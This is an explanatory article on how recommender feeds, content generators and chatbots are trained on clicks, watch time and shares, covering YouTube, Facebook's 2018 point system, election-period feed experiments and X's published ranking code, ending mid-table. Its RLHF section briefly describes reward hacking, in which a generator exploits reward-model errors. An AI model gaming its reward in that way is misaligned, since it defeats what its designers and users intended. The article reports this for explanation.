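# Neural networks trained on engagement: recommender feeds, content generators and chatbots optimised for clicks, shares and likes

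## How a neural network is trained on engagement

Many neural networks in daily use are trained on what people click, watch, like, share or comment on. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and training changes those values until the program's output fits a target. For a social media feed, video app, advertising system or chatbot, the target often comes from an engagement metric. An engagement metric is a logged user action, such as a like or the number of seconds spent watching a video, that a company uses to score content or a model.

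Engagement is broader than virality, which is the spread of an item from person to person through sharing. If a platform shows a video to ten million people who watch it to the end but never share it, the video has high engagement but no virality. Engineers usually use both as proxies, which are measurable quantities they optimise in place of what they want. A server can log a click within milliseconds, but it cannot log whether the viewer benefited from an evening of viewing.

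Developers can use engagement in training as a label, a reward or a filter. In a feed, the label is how a user reacted to an item, and a ranking model learns to predict that reaction for each candidate item. For a generator, a model that produces new text, images or video, engagement supplies the reward, which is a score that training tries to increase. Developers can also use engagement as a filter by picking popular posts as the examples a language model learns to imitate.

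### From logged actions to a sorted feed

Each time an app shows somebody a post, it stores a record of the person, the post and what the person then did. Engineers turn the record into labels, one for each action they care about: 1 if the user commented, 0 if not, and likewise for likes, shares and so on. The network receives facts about the user and the post as input, and outputs a probability for each action. Training then compares each probability *p* with its label *y* and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

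loss = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

If the user commented, the loss is about 3.9 when the network had put the probability of a comment at 0.02, and about 0.7 when it had put it at 0.5.

Nothing in this step favours comments. A network that correctly forecasts silence does just as well as one that correctly forecasts an argument. The push towards engagement comes afterwards, when the platform uses the forecasts to order the feed:

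score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ · P(a | u, i)

Here *u* is the user, *i* is the item, and *a* runs over the predicted actions. The weight *wₐ* sets how much each action counts, and the feed shows the items with the highest scores first. An action that signals annoyance, such as hiding a post, can have a negative weight.

The weights given to each action can change which post ranks first, even when the network's predictions stay the same. Suppose a like counts 1 and a comment counts 10. A holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A political complaint with a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment scores 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, so it ranks first. If a comment counted 1, the photo would rank first, with 0.11 to the complaint's 0.08. Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" was in large part a change to such weights. X's For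 You feed uses the same kind of weighted sum with a longer list of actions.

The app logs how users react to the new order, and those records become training data for the next round. The network therefore learns most about the kinds of items that earlier versions ranked near the top.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube's early recommendation features were designed to increase views. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a 2012 blog post, YouTube conceded that this had rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that kept people watching. The company changed its search results and suggestions to favour videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including the videos watched next. It kept the change even though views immediately dropped by 20%, according to its 2021 post *On YouTube's recommendation system*.

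Four years after that switch, Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, publicly described a neural network version with two stages. One network uses a person's history to cut a library of millions of videos down to a few hundred candidates, and a ranking network scores those. According to The Morning Paper's summary, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), the models had about a billion parameters and learned from hundreds of billions of examples. The ranking network predicted expected watch time. Its designers had found that ranking by click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times a video appeared) often promoted deceptive videos that people abandoned.

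YouTube used weighted logistic regression to predict watch time instead of clicks. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, which is the number of clicked impressions divided by the number of unclicked ones, where an impression is one showing of a video to one person. The weighted version multiplies each clicked impression by the time the person then watched, so the odds become total watch time divided by the number of unclicked impressions. When clicks are rare, this is very nearly the average watch time per impression.

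For example, a tutorial might get 20 clicks in 1,000 impressions, with 300 seconds of viewing per click. Its weighted odds are 6,000 seconds watched divided by 980 impressions without a click, or 6.1, close to the true average of 6 seconds per impression. A video with a misleading thumbnail might get 60 clicks in 1,000 impressions, but if people leave after 30 seconds, its weighted odds are only 1,800 / 940, or 1.9. The misleading video has three times the tutorial's click-through rate, but the tutorial has about three times the expected watch time.

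Watch time also counted hours that viewers did not think were well spent. YouTube's 2021 post, written by someone who had spent over a decade building the system, gives the example of staying up late watching random videos when a language lesson would have been a better use of the time. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people answer surveys, so the company trained another model to predict how other viewers would have answered, and checked its predictions against real answers left out of the training. A spokeswoman quoted by Fortune (2019) said YouTube's "focus on satisfaction" began in 2016, the year the watch-time paper appeared.

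In a September 2026 interview reported by PPC Land, a marketing news site, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, Todd Beaupré, said that no single metric is a good indicator of value. He said the weights differ between people, and for the same person from one moment to the next. Time spent may count for more on a television, and a like for more on a phone, where liking takes less effort. The weights in the scoring formula would then depend on the user and the setting. YouTube gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much watch time still dominates.

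In *FlowTime*, written partly at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe an industry moving from click-through rate towards watch time, which they call a proxy for satisfaction. They also show that this proxy is noisy, because two people with the same interest in a video can have quite different watch times. One either skips at once or watches to the end, while the other watches part of it. For the first viewer, predicting the average gives a duration that almost never occurs, so the researchers' system models the whole spread of likely watch times.

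### Training a generator

While a ranker can only choose among existing posts, a generator can create a new post that would outrank them. Developers usually train generators for engagement by adapting reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they also use to turn raw language models into helpful assistants. Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and trains the model to make high-scoring ones more likely.

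Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the early recipe. Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue web text and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions and good replies. They then collect judgements of which of two replies is better and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts a rating or reaction. Finally, the language model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring replies. To train on engagement, a developer follows the same steps but replaces the judgements with clicks, likes or thumbs-up.

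Raw scores alone are a poor guide because a predicted click rate of 3% may be excellent for an insurance advert but bad for a free game. Many systems therefore add a critic, which estimates the score to expect for a given prompt. The update then raises the probability of outputs that score above the estimate and lowers the probability of those that score below it (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

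*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the standard objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

maximise over π:  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

The symbol π stands for the generator under training, which assigns a probability to every possible output *y* for a prompt *x*. The reward model's score for that output is *r(x, y)*, and E[ ] denotes the average over prompts and over the outputs the generator samples. The starting model, frozen before this stage of training, is π₀. The last term is the KL penalty. KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

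KL( π ‖ π₀ ) = Σᵧ π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

It equals zero when the two models behave identically, and grows as the new model puts more probability on outputs that were unlikely under the old one. The number β sets how heavily training penalises this difference.

The problem has an exact solution, in which the best generator is the starting model reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

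π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where *Z(x)* only makes the probabilities add up to one. A toy case shows what β does. Suppose the starting model writes a sober advert 99% of the time and a lurid one 1% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β = 1, the optimal generator writes the lurid advert 2.7% of the time. With β = 0.2 the share is 60%, and with β = 0.1 it is 99.6%. The adverts and their scores have not changed.

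The penalty helps prevent reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in a way the designers did not intend. A reward model is reliable only for outputs resembling those it learned from, and optimisation tends to find outputs that it scores wrongly. Without the penalty, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a generator can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit these errors. Staying near the starting model also keeps the outputs fluent and varied.

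The penalty cannot correct the choice of reward. If lurid adverts do get more clicks, the reward model has made no error, and a generator that writes them is doing what the objective specifies. With a large β, the generator still drifts towards such adverts, but more slowly.

### When more time means less benefit

The case for training on engagement rests on inferring what people want from what they do, which economists call revealed preference. YouTube made this inference explicitly in its 2012 post, writing that if people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". Revealed preference often differs from stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) analyses what happens when a platform sees only behaviour.

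The model starts from the example of a party. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host takes this for enthusiasm and refills it. But the guest may have been hoping that somebody would move the bowl. If it had held salad, the guest would have welcomed the refill. Like the host, the platform in the model means well. It earns nothing from wasted time but mistakes it for enthusiasm.

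The model treats a user as two decision-makers. System 2, the deliberate one, gets an average value *v* from each item while its interest lasts, and its interest survives each item with probability *q*. Each item also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. System 1, the impulsive one, reacts only to the item on the screen. An item appeals to system 1 with probability *p*, called the moreishness of the content, and when it does, the person goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop.

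A session then has two parts. For 1/(1 − q) items on average, the deliberate self is interested and gains *v − W* per item. After that it would like to leave, but the impulsive self holds on for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs *W* and brings nothing. Adding the parts gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the person foresees this and never opens the app, so both quantities are zero.

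Let *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, and let the platform raise only the moreishness of what it shows:

| Moreishness *p* | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Raising *p* from 0 to 0.8 lengthens the session by 40% and cuts the benefit by 40%. A platform that keeps optimising for session length will settle at 20 items, where the user gets no benefit from the visit. If it goes one step further, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that varies, the setting with the most engagement gives the user zero benefit.

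A platform cannot detect this from session length, because better content also lengthens sessions. If the platform leaves *p* at zero and raises *q* to about 0.93, people again view 14 items, but the benefit is 14 instead of 6. An A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to one of two versions, would show the same 40% gain in items viewed for both changes. Return visits are a better clue but a late one, because at *p* = 0.8 the visit is still worth making and users keep coming back to a feed that serves them worse than before.

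But Kleinberg and colleagues also show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value per item. Moreish content can also be good for people if it is more enjoyable. If *v* rises by 0.4 as *p* goes from 0 to 1 in the example above, the benefit climbs from 10 to 11 at *p* = 0.5, then falls to 9.2 at *p* = 0.8. Engagement and benefit can differ even when people aren't impulsive. For example, a series of long instructional videos holds people for longer than one short clip that answers the question, and leaves them worse off.

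The model is theoretical, and its simplifications matter. It assumes that items do not depend on one another, that nobody forms a habit, and that the deliberate self is right about what the person really wants. Someone who watches an hour of comedy clips and regrets it the next morning may have been right to watch them. A platform could measure the gap the model describes by asking people how long they meant to stay and comparing their answers with how long they stayed. In the example with *p* = 0.8, that gap is four items out of 14.

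Satisfaction surveys also have limits, because they record a viewer's opinion of a video but not its effect on everyone else. YouTube wrote in a 2021 post that someone might report being very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat, but that the company still does not want to recommend it.

### What earns clicks and shares

The clearest causal evidence on clicks comes from Upworthy, an American news site that tested several headlines for the same story on randomly chosen readers. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 105,000 of these headline variants, which drew 5.7 million clicks from 370 million impressions. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by a relative 2.3%, from an average of about 1.54% to about 1.58%, while positive words lowered it. The effect is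 small, but the wording caused it, because the story stayed the same and headlines were assigned at random.

Sharing is much more strongly associated with hostility between groups. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word referring to the opposing political side was associated with a 67% increase in the odds of a share. Such words predicted sharing more strongly than negative emotional language in general. However, the study was observational, and politicians may well name their opponents most often on big news days, so the news itself probably accounts for some of the 67% increase.

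Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, dealt with part of that problem by comparing posts by the same user. They gathered every post linking to a news site on seven platforms in January 2024, more than 10 million, and rated the sites using the pooled judgements of fact-checkers, journalists and academics. A user's links to the lowest-quality sites received roughly 7% more likes and reshares than the same user's links to the highest-quality sites. Differences in follower numbers between users cannot explain this gap, but differences in how users write posts about low-quality and high-quality sites might.

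The pattern held on all seven platforms, both left-leaning and right-leaning. It held even on Mastodon, which has no engagement-based ranking, so an algorithm cannot have created the gap there. This suggests that the audience's taste is one source of the gap. On X, the only platform that supplied view counts, low-quality links also got more views, but this relationship was only a fifth as strong as the one for engagement, so the extra exposure does not fully explain the extra engagement. High-quality news still got far more engagement in total, because people post much more of it.

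A 7% edge is modest for one post, but a ranking model applies it to every post it sorts, and a generator with the same target could learn to write posts that have it. It is less clear how far the edge carries over to other metrics. YouTube reported that total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos. Content that attracts clicks can therefore reduce watch time, which fits the earlier experience with misleading thumbnails, although YouTube's figure comes from its own post defending its recommendations.

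## Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked the News Feed, the personalised scroll of posts where people spent most of their time on the platform. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the feed would favour what friends and family shared and carry less from publishers and brands (Reuters, *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’*, 2018). In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, explained that Facebook already ranked posts by how many people reacted, commented or shared, and would now also predict which posts a person would want to discuss with friends, such as a request for advice or a news article that started a long argument in the comments. He warned that Pages, the public accounts of publishers and businesses, would lose reach, with the smallest losses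 for Pages whose posts prompted discussion between friends.

Zuckerberg said research had found that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The company also had a commercial reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on leaked internal documents, reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. People had been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. Facebook's teams studied the decline but never found a definite cause.

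### The point system

Facebook called the new score "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five. A "significant" comment, a message, an RSVP or a reshare (presumably one with text added) earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook ranked the feed to maximise these points, and also used them to measure whether the change was working.

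The example below is invented but uses the reported values. One post is a cousin's graduation photo and the other is an article about a school-board dispute. The percentages are the chances that a particular user takes each action.

| Action | Points | Graduation photo | School-board article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 4% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% (love) | 3% (angry) |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.5% | 2% |
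| Reshare with text | 30 | 0.1% | 1% |

If every action counted one point, the photo would score higher, with 0.246 to the article's 0.10. With the 2018 values, the photo scores 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.58, while the article scores 0.04 + 0.15 + 0.60 + 0.30 = 1.09 and ranks first. The photo could rank first if its friendship multiplier were about 1.9 times the article's, but the press reports do not include the multipliers' sizes.

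The angry reaction became the best-known part of the formula, although it supplies only 0.15 of the article's 1.09 points. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article based on internal documents, traced its weight over time. Facebook had counted each emoji reaction as five likes since 2017, before the MSI announcement, on the theory that choosing an emoji took more effort and showed stronger feeling. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticised the Post's headline for singling out anger when "love" and "haha" had received the same boost. Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

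By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, low-quality news and anti-vaccine posts. Staff proposed lower weights for "angry", "wow" and "haha" that year, but the company declined to adopt them worldwide. Some employees were reluctant to value one emotion less than another, and one argued that posts which make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. Later research showed that users disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, which helped settle the dispute.

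After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, while their activity on the platform did not change. Part of the reason may be that people rarely used the angry button. They pressed it 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes, or about once for every 147. In the example above, the article stays ahead without the angry points because most of its score comes from comments and reshares.

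Other weights caused trouble too. A comment containing only a full stop counted as much as 15 likes until the 2020 revision, and live video could get a weight of up to 600. The scores also had no ceiling. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion, so those posts stayed at the top of the feed even when Facebook halved their scores as a penalty.

### What Facebook's researchers found

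Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had achieved much of what the business wanted. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in repeated surveys that summer, many people said the quality of their feeds had dropped. According to Hagey and Horwitz, researchers concluded in later memos that the harm from weighting reshares and comments heavily had outweighed the benefits, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

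The researchers paid particular attention to downstream MSI, a component that raised a post's score if Facebook predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. For example, a post might have a 1% chance of a reshare, and each reshare might lead to four significant comments further down the chain. Counted in full, those comments would add 0.01 × 4 × 30 = 1.2 points, more than the school-board article earned from all of its direct reactions. A post could therefore rank highly for a user who was unlikely to respond to it, if people further down the chain were likely to respond.

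In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach viewers who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Early tests then showed that reducing the downstream component for political and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. The team behind it wanted a wider change. According to a memo by the team's leader, Anna Stepanov, Zuckerberg was open to testing one but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political content.

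Facebook disputed that its ranking was to blame for political division. Its spokesman Andy Stone pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people would find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to limit the damage. He also said the company had reduced engagement signals for politics because their disadvantages there outweighed their benefits.

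The leaked documents are strong evidence of which weights Facebook used, what its staff believed and which proposals managers turned down, but much weaker evidence of how much harm the formula did. Newspaper accounts mostly quote conclusions without sample sizes or margins of error, and many of the warnings came from employees whose job was to look for problems. Finding more misinformation among reshares also does not show how much of it people would have seen under the old ranking. The internal tests that changed one weight at a time come closest to showing this, but press reports give only the direction of their results.

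### How publishers, parties and users adapted

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was spreading while self-care articles and animal posts did poorly. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Peretti said his staff felt pressure either to make bad content or to underperform. He had a commercial interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But Nieman Lab (2021) recalled a 2019 report that fitted his account. It found that articles on abortion, religion and guns had gained ground and that angry reactions dominated many publishers' pages.

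Political parties described similar incentives. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the new algorithm had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents earned the most engagement, and the researchers heard related complaints in Taiwan and India. These are the parties' own explanations, and parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their attacks. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count starts after the Catalan independence clashes of autumn 2017, which could explain much of the rise.

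Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analysed this kind of adaptation mathematically. In their model, each creator makes one item and decides how much to invest in its quality, *Q*, and in gimmicks, *G*. Gimmicks are anything that attracts engagement but makes the item worse for the user, such as a misleading headline or gratuitous insults. In the simplest version,

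engagement = Q + G

cost to the creator = Q + γG, where 0 ≤ γ < 1

benefit to the user = Q − G/t + α

Here γ is the effort a gimmick takes relative to the same amount of quality, *t* is the user's tolerance for gimmicks, and α is the benefit of an item made with no effort. The platform shows the item with the highest engagement among those that are at least as good for the user as leaving the app. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows their item.

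Suppose gimmicks take no effort (γ = 0) and *t* and α both equal 1. A creator who invests nothing in quality can add one unit of gimmicks before the user leaves, for an engagement of 1. If another creator invests 0.5 in quality, the user will tolerate 1.5 units of gimmicks, and engagement rises to 2. Quality and gimmicks therefore increase together, but the user's benefit is zero in both cases. If the platform instead picked at random from the acceptable items, creators would have no reason to invest in either, and the user would get a benefit of 1 from plain, effortless posts.

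Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users have the same tolerance, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality, but leaves users worse off than random selection whenever α is positive. When tolerances differ, either engagement ranking or random selection can be better for users. Engagement ranking can then also produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because creators may each aim at a small group of users and invest very little.

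Another result is that making gimmicks harder to produce can reduce quality. If gimmicks take no effort, a creator willing to put in one unit of effort can reach a quality of 1. If gimmicks take half as much effort as quality, the same creator has to put part of that effort into the gimmicks needed to compete, and reaches a quality of only one third. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms might therefore improve content by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game them. That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that users can tell how good an item is before they open it, which is often untrue of clickbait.

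They also looked for the predicted link between quality and gimmicks in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, who had rated how angry each tweet's author seemed. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But they used likes to measure quality, and likes are also a form of engagement, so the result could simply mean that anger attracts likes.

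Ordinary users also respond to likes, even when they have no traffic to protect. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. They trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish. They compared the likes and shares each person received for outrage on one day with how much outrage that person posted the next time they tweeted.

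When feedback on outrage doubled, for example from five likes and shares to ten, people expressed 2–3% more outrage on their next day of tweeting. The analysis adjusted for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received. The effect was smaller for people with a longer history on Twitter, as one would expect if they had already learned what their audience rewarded. People in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was more common, also responded less to likes, apparently because they could see what was normal from the posts around them.

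A 2–3% change is small, and it is unclear how much it builds up over months. A real event could also cause both more likes for tweets about it and more outrage the next day, although Brady and colleagues found the same pattern when they allowed for shocks on particular days. Two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with 240 people in total, supported the conclusion that approval encourages outrage. This effect doesn't require a ranking algorithm, but a feed that rewards comments and reshares can strengthen it by showing a provocative post to more people who might approve of it.

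### Three experiments during the 2020 election

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics and Meta researchers changed the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers for three months and surveyed their political views. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block the results. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, another removed reshared posts, and a third showed people less content from sources with similar politics to their own.

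*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reported the chronological feed experiment, which covered both Facebook and Instagram. The volunteers were already heavy users. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user. Those with the chronological feed spent 37% more than average, or about a fifth less than the ranked-feed group.

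On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts by 43%, from about 3.2% of the feed to 1.8%. But it increased content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, from 2.6% to about 4.4%, and political content by 15.2%. Ranking posts by prediction was therefore showing people more incivility but less content from untrustworthy sources. Even so, the two groups did not differ significantly in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes at the end.

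Removing reshares had clearer effects on content. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) found that removing them cut the political news people saw by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, which supports the internal researchers' concern about reshares. People also clicked and reacted less. Polarisation again did not change significantly, but people knew less about the news.

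The third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), included 23,377 Facebook users and ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. The researchers reduced the share of content that came from like-minded friends, Pages and groups from 53.7% to 36.2% of what people saw. Much of the replacement content came from sources with no clear political leaning, and the share from the opposing side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. Posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55% of views. Time on Facebook did not change significantly, and people became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

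Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes, including hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. The study was large enough to rule out effects of more than 0.12 standard deviations. Another experiment from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. It also found no detectable effects from removing political adverts for six weeks.

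These results are good evidence that changing an adult's feed for three months during a heated election does little to their politics. Three months may be too short to undo the effects of years of use, and Nyhan and colleagues note that adding like-minded content could have a larger effect than removing it. A later experiment on X did find effects on attitudes.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the adaptation that worried Peretti and the Polish party. The researchers changed what a small group of people saw, while publishers and politicians kept writing for the ranked feed that everyone else used. If engagement ranking had made political posts nastier across the platform, both groups would have seen them. Facebook had also reduced downstream MSI for political and health posts before the experiments began, and it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero the month they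 started, so the comparison was with a milder formula than the one from 2018.

### The emergency measures

Facebook changed the ranked feed again while the experiments were running. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election, some intended to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which affected their comparison group. Using a separate set of Meta data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

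That could account for much, but probably not all, of the difference between the feeds. In the original experiment, the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If the emergency measures had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% for the whole period, the ranked feed would still have had about 22% less than the chronological feed without them. The measures were in force for only a little over half of the experiment, which would make the correction smaller, but a surge in election misinformation may have hidden some of their effect. The calculation is also rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, one by ratings of news outlets and the other by whether the person or Page posting it had been reported at least twice.

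Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues thought this was not enough, because readers could not have known that the system had changed partway through the study. *Science*, which had published the study, ran an editorial alongside the criticism to make the caveat more prominent, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta has not disclosed the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes, so outside researchers cannot separate their effects from those of the ordinary ranking formula.

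## The For You feed on X

X (formerly Twitter) has published much of the code behind its main feed, For You, whereas the public knows Facebook's 2018 weights only from leaked documents. People see For You when they open the app. It mixes posts from accounts they follow with posts from strangers, and a neural network predicts which posts each person will react to. In 2023, when researchers collected the data for two of the studies below, users could also choose a Following tab, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first.

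Twitter first released ranking code in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. X released a redesigned system in January 2026 and added to it in May. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reported a third release in August that was 10 to 15 times larger.

### From thousands of posts to one feed

When someone opens the feed, the software first gathers candidate posts from two sources, according to the description that X (2026) published with the code. One component, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the person follows. Another, Phoenix, searches for posts from all other accounts.

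Phoenix searches with two neural networks, a design known as a two-tower model. One network turns a user's characteristics and past engagement into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns each post into a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and keeps the posts with the highest totals. Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for football and one for politics. A football fan at (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.74 with a match report at (0.8, 0.2) and 0.18 with a campaign post at (0.1, 0.9). Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, most of which have no such clear meaning.

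Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and those from accounts the user has blocked or muted. The rest go to the ranking model, which is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released openly. The ranker takes in a sequence of posts the user engaged with and predicts what the user will do with each candidate, much as a language model takes in a sequence of words and predicts the next one. The sequence covers the last 128 posts, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*.

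In the May version, the ranker estimates how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions in response to a candidate post. X treats eleven of these as good signs: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking on the post, visiting the author's profile, watching a video, expanding a photo, sharing, lingering, and following the author. The other four are marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting. The software combines the probabilities in the usual weighted sum, with negative weights on the last four.

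X's engineers also stop the transformer from comparing candidate posts with one another. A post therefore gets the same score whatever it is competing against, and the software can store that score for later. But the network cannot detect that it has given high scores to ten similar quarrels in a row, so later steps have to deal with repetition.

JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through the August code with the help of AI, describes those steps. The first post by an author keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. These figures fit the formula

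multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 · (½)ᵏ

where *k* is the number of posts by the same author already ranked higher. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep only 75% of their score, and so do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. The software may also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th place. A few thousand candidates enter this process, and 35 posts reach the screen.

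### Who sets the weights

Twitter's engineers built much of the 2023 system by hand. X's older repository lists many separate components, including SimClusters, which sorted users into communities. Engineers also chose which facts to compute for the ranking network, such as how often a user had liked an author's earlier posts. X wrote in 2026 that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and relied on the transformer to find such patterns in the engagement history.

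But people still choose the weights. PostEverywhere, a software vendor, reproduces the 2023 values from Twitter's documentation. A like counted 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 75. Negative feedback counted −74 and a report −369. In the August 2026 code, according to JOPR, a like still counted 0.5, but a reply had fallen to 5. Copying a post's link counted 20 and a report −234.

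The weights multiply predictions about what one viewer will do, not counts of what other people have already done. After the August release, some people missed this, divided 234 (the weight for a report, ignoring its minus sign) by 0.5 (the weight for a like), and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that a small weight would make them irrelevant. If the network predicts a 1 in 100,000 chance that a viewer will report a post, a weight of −234 takes 0.0023 off the score, about as much as a 0.5% chance of a like adds.

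The invented example below shows how the change in weights could affect a feed. It compares two posts, a photograph of a nebula and a provocation about immigration. The August value for "not interested" comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of Anthropic's Claude.

| Action | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight | Nebula photo | Provocation |
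|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 | 0.02% | 0.1% |

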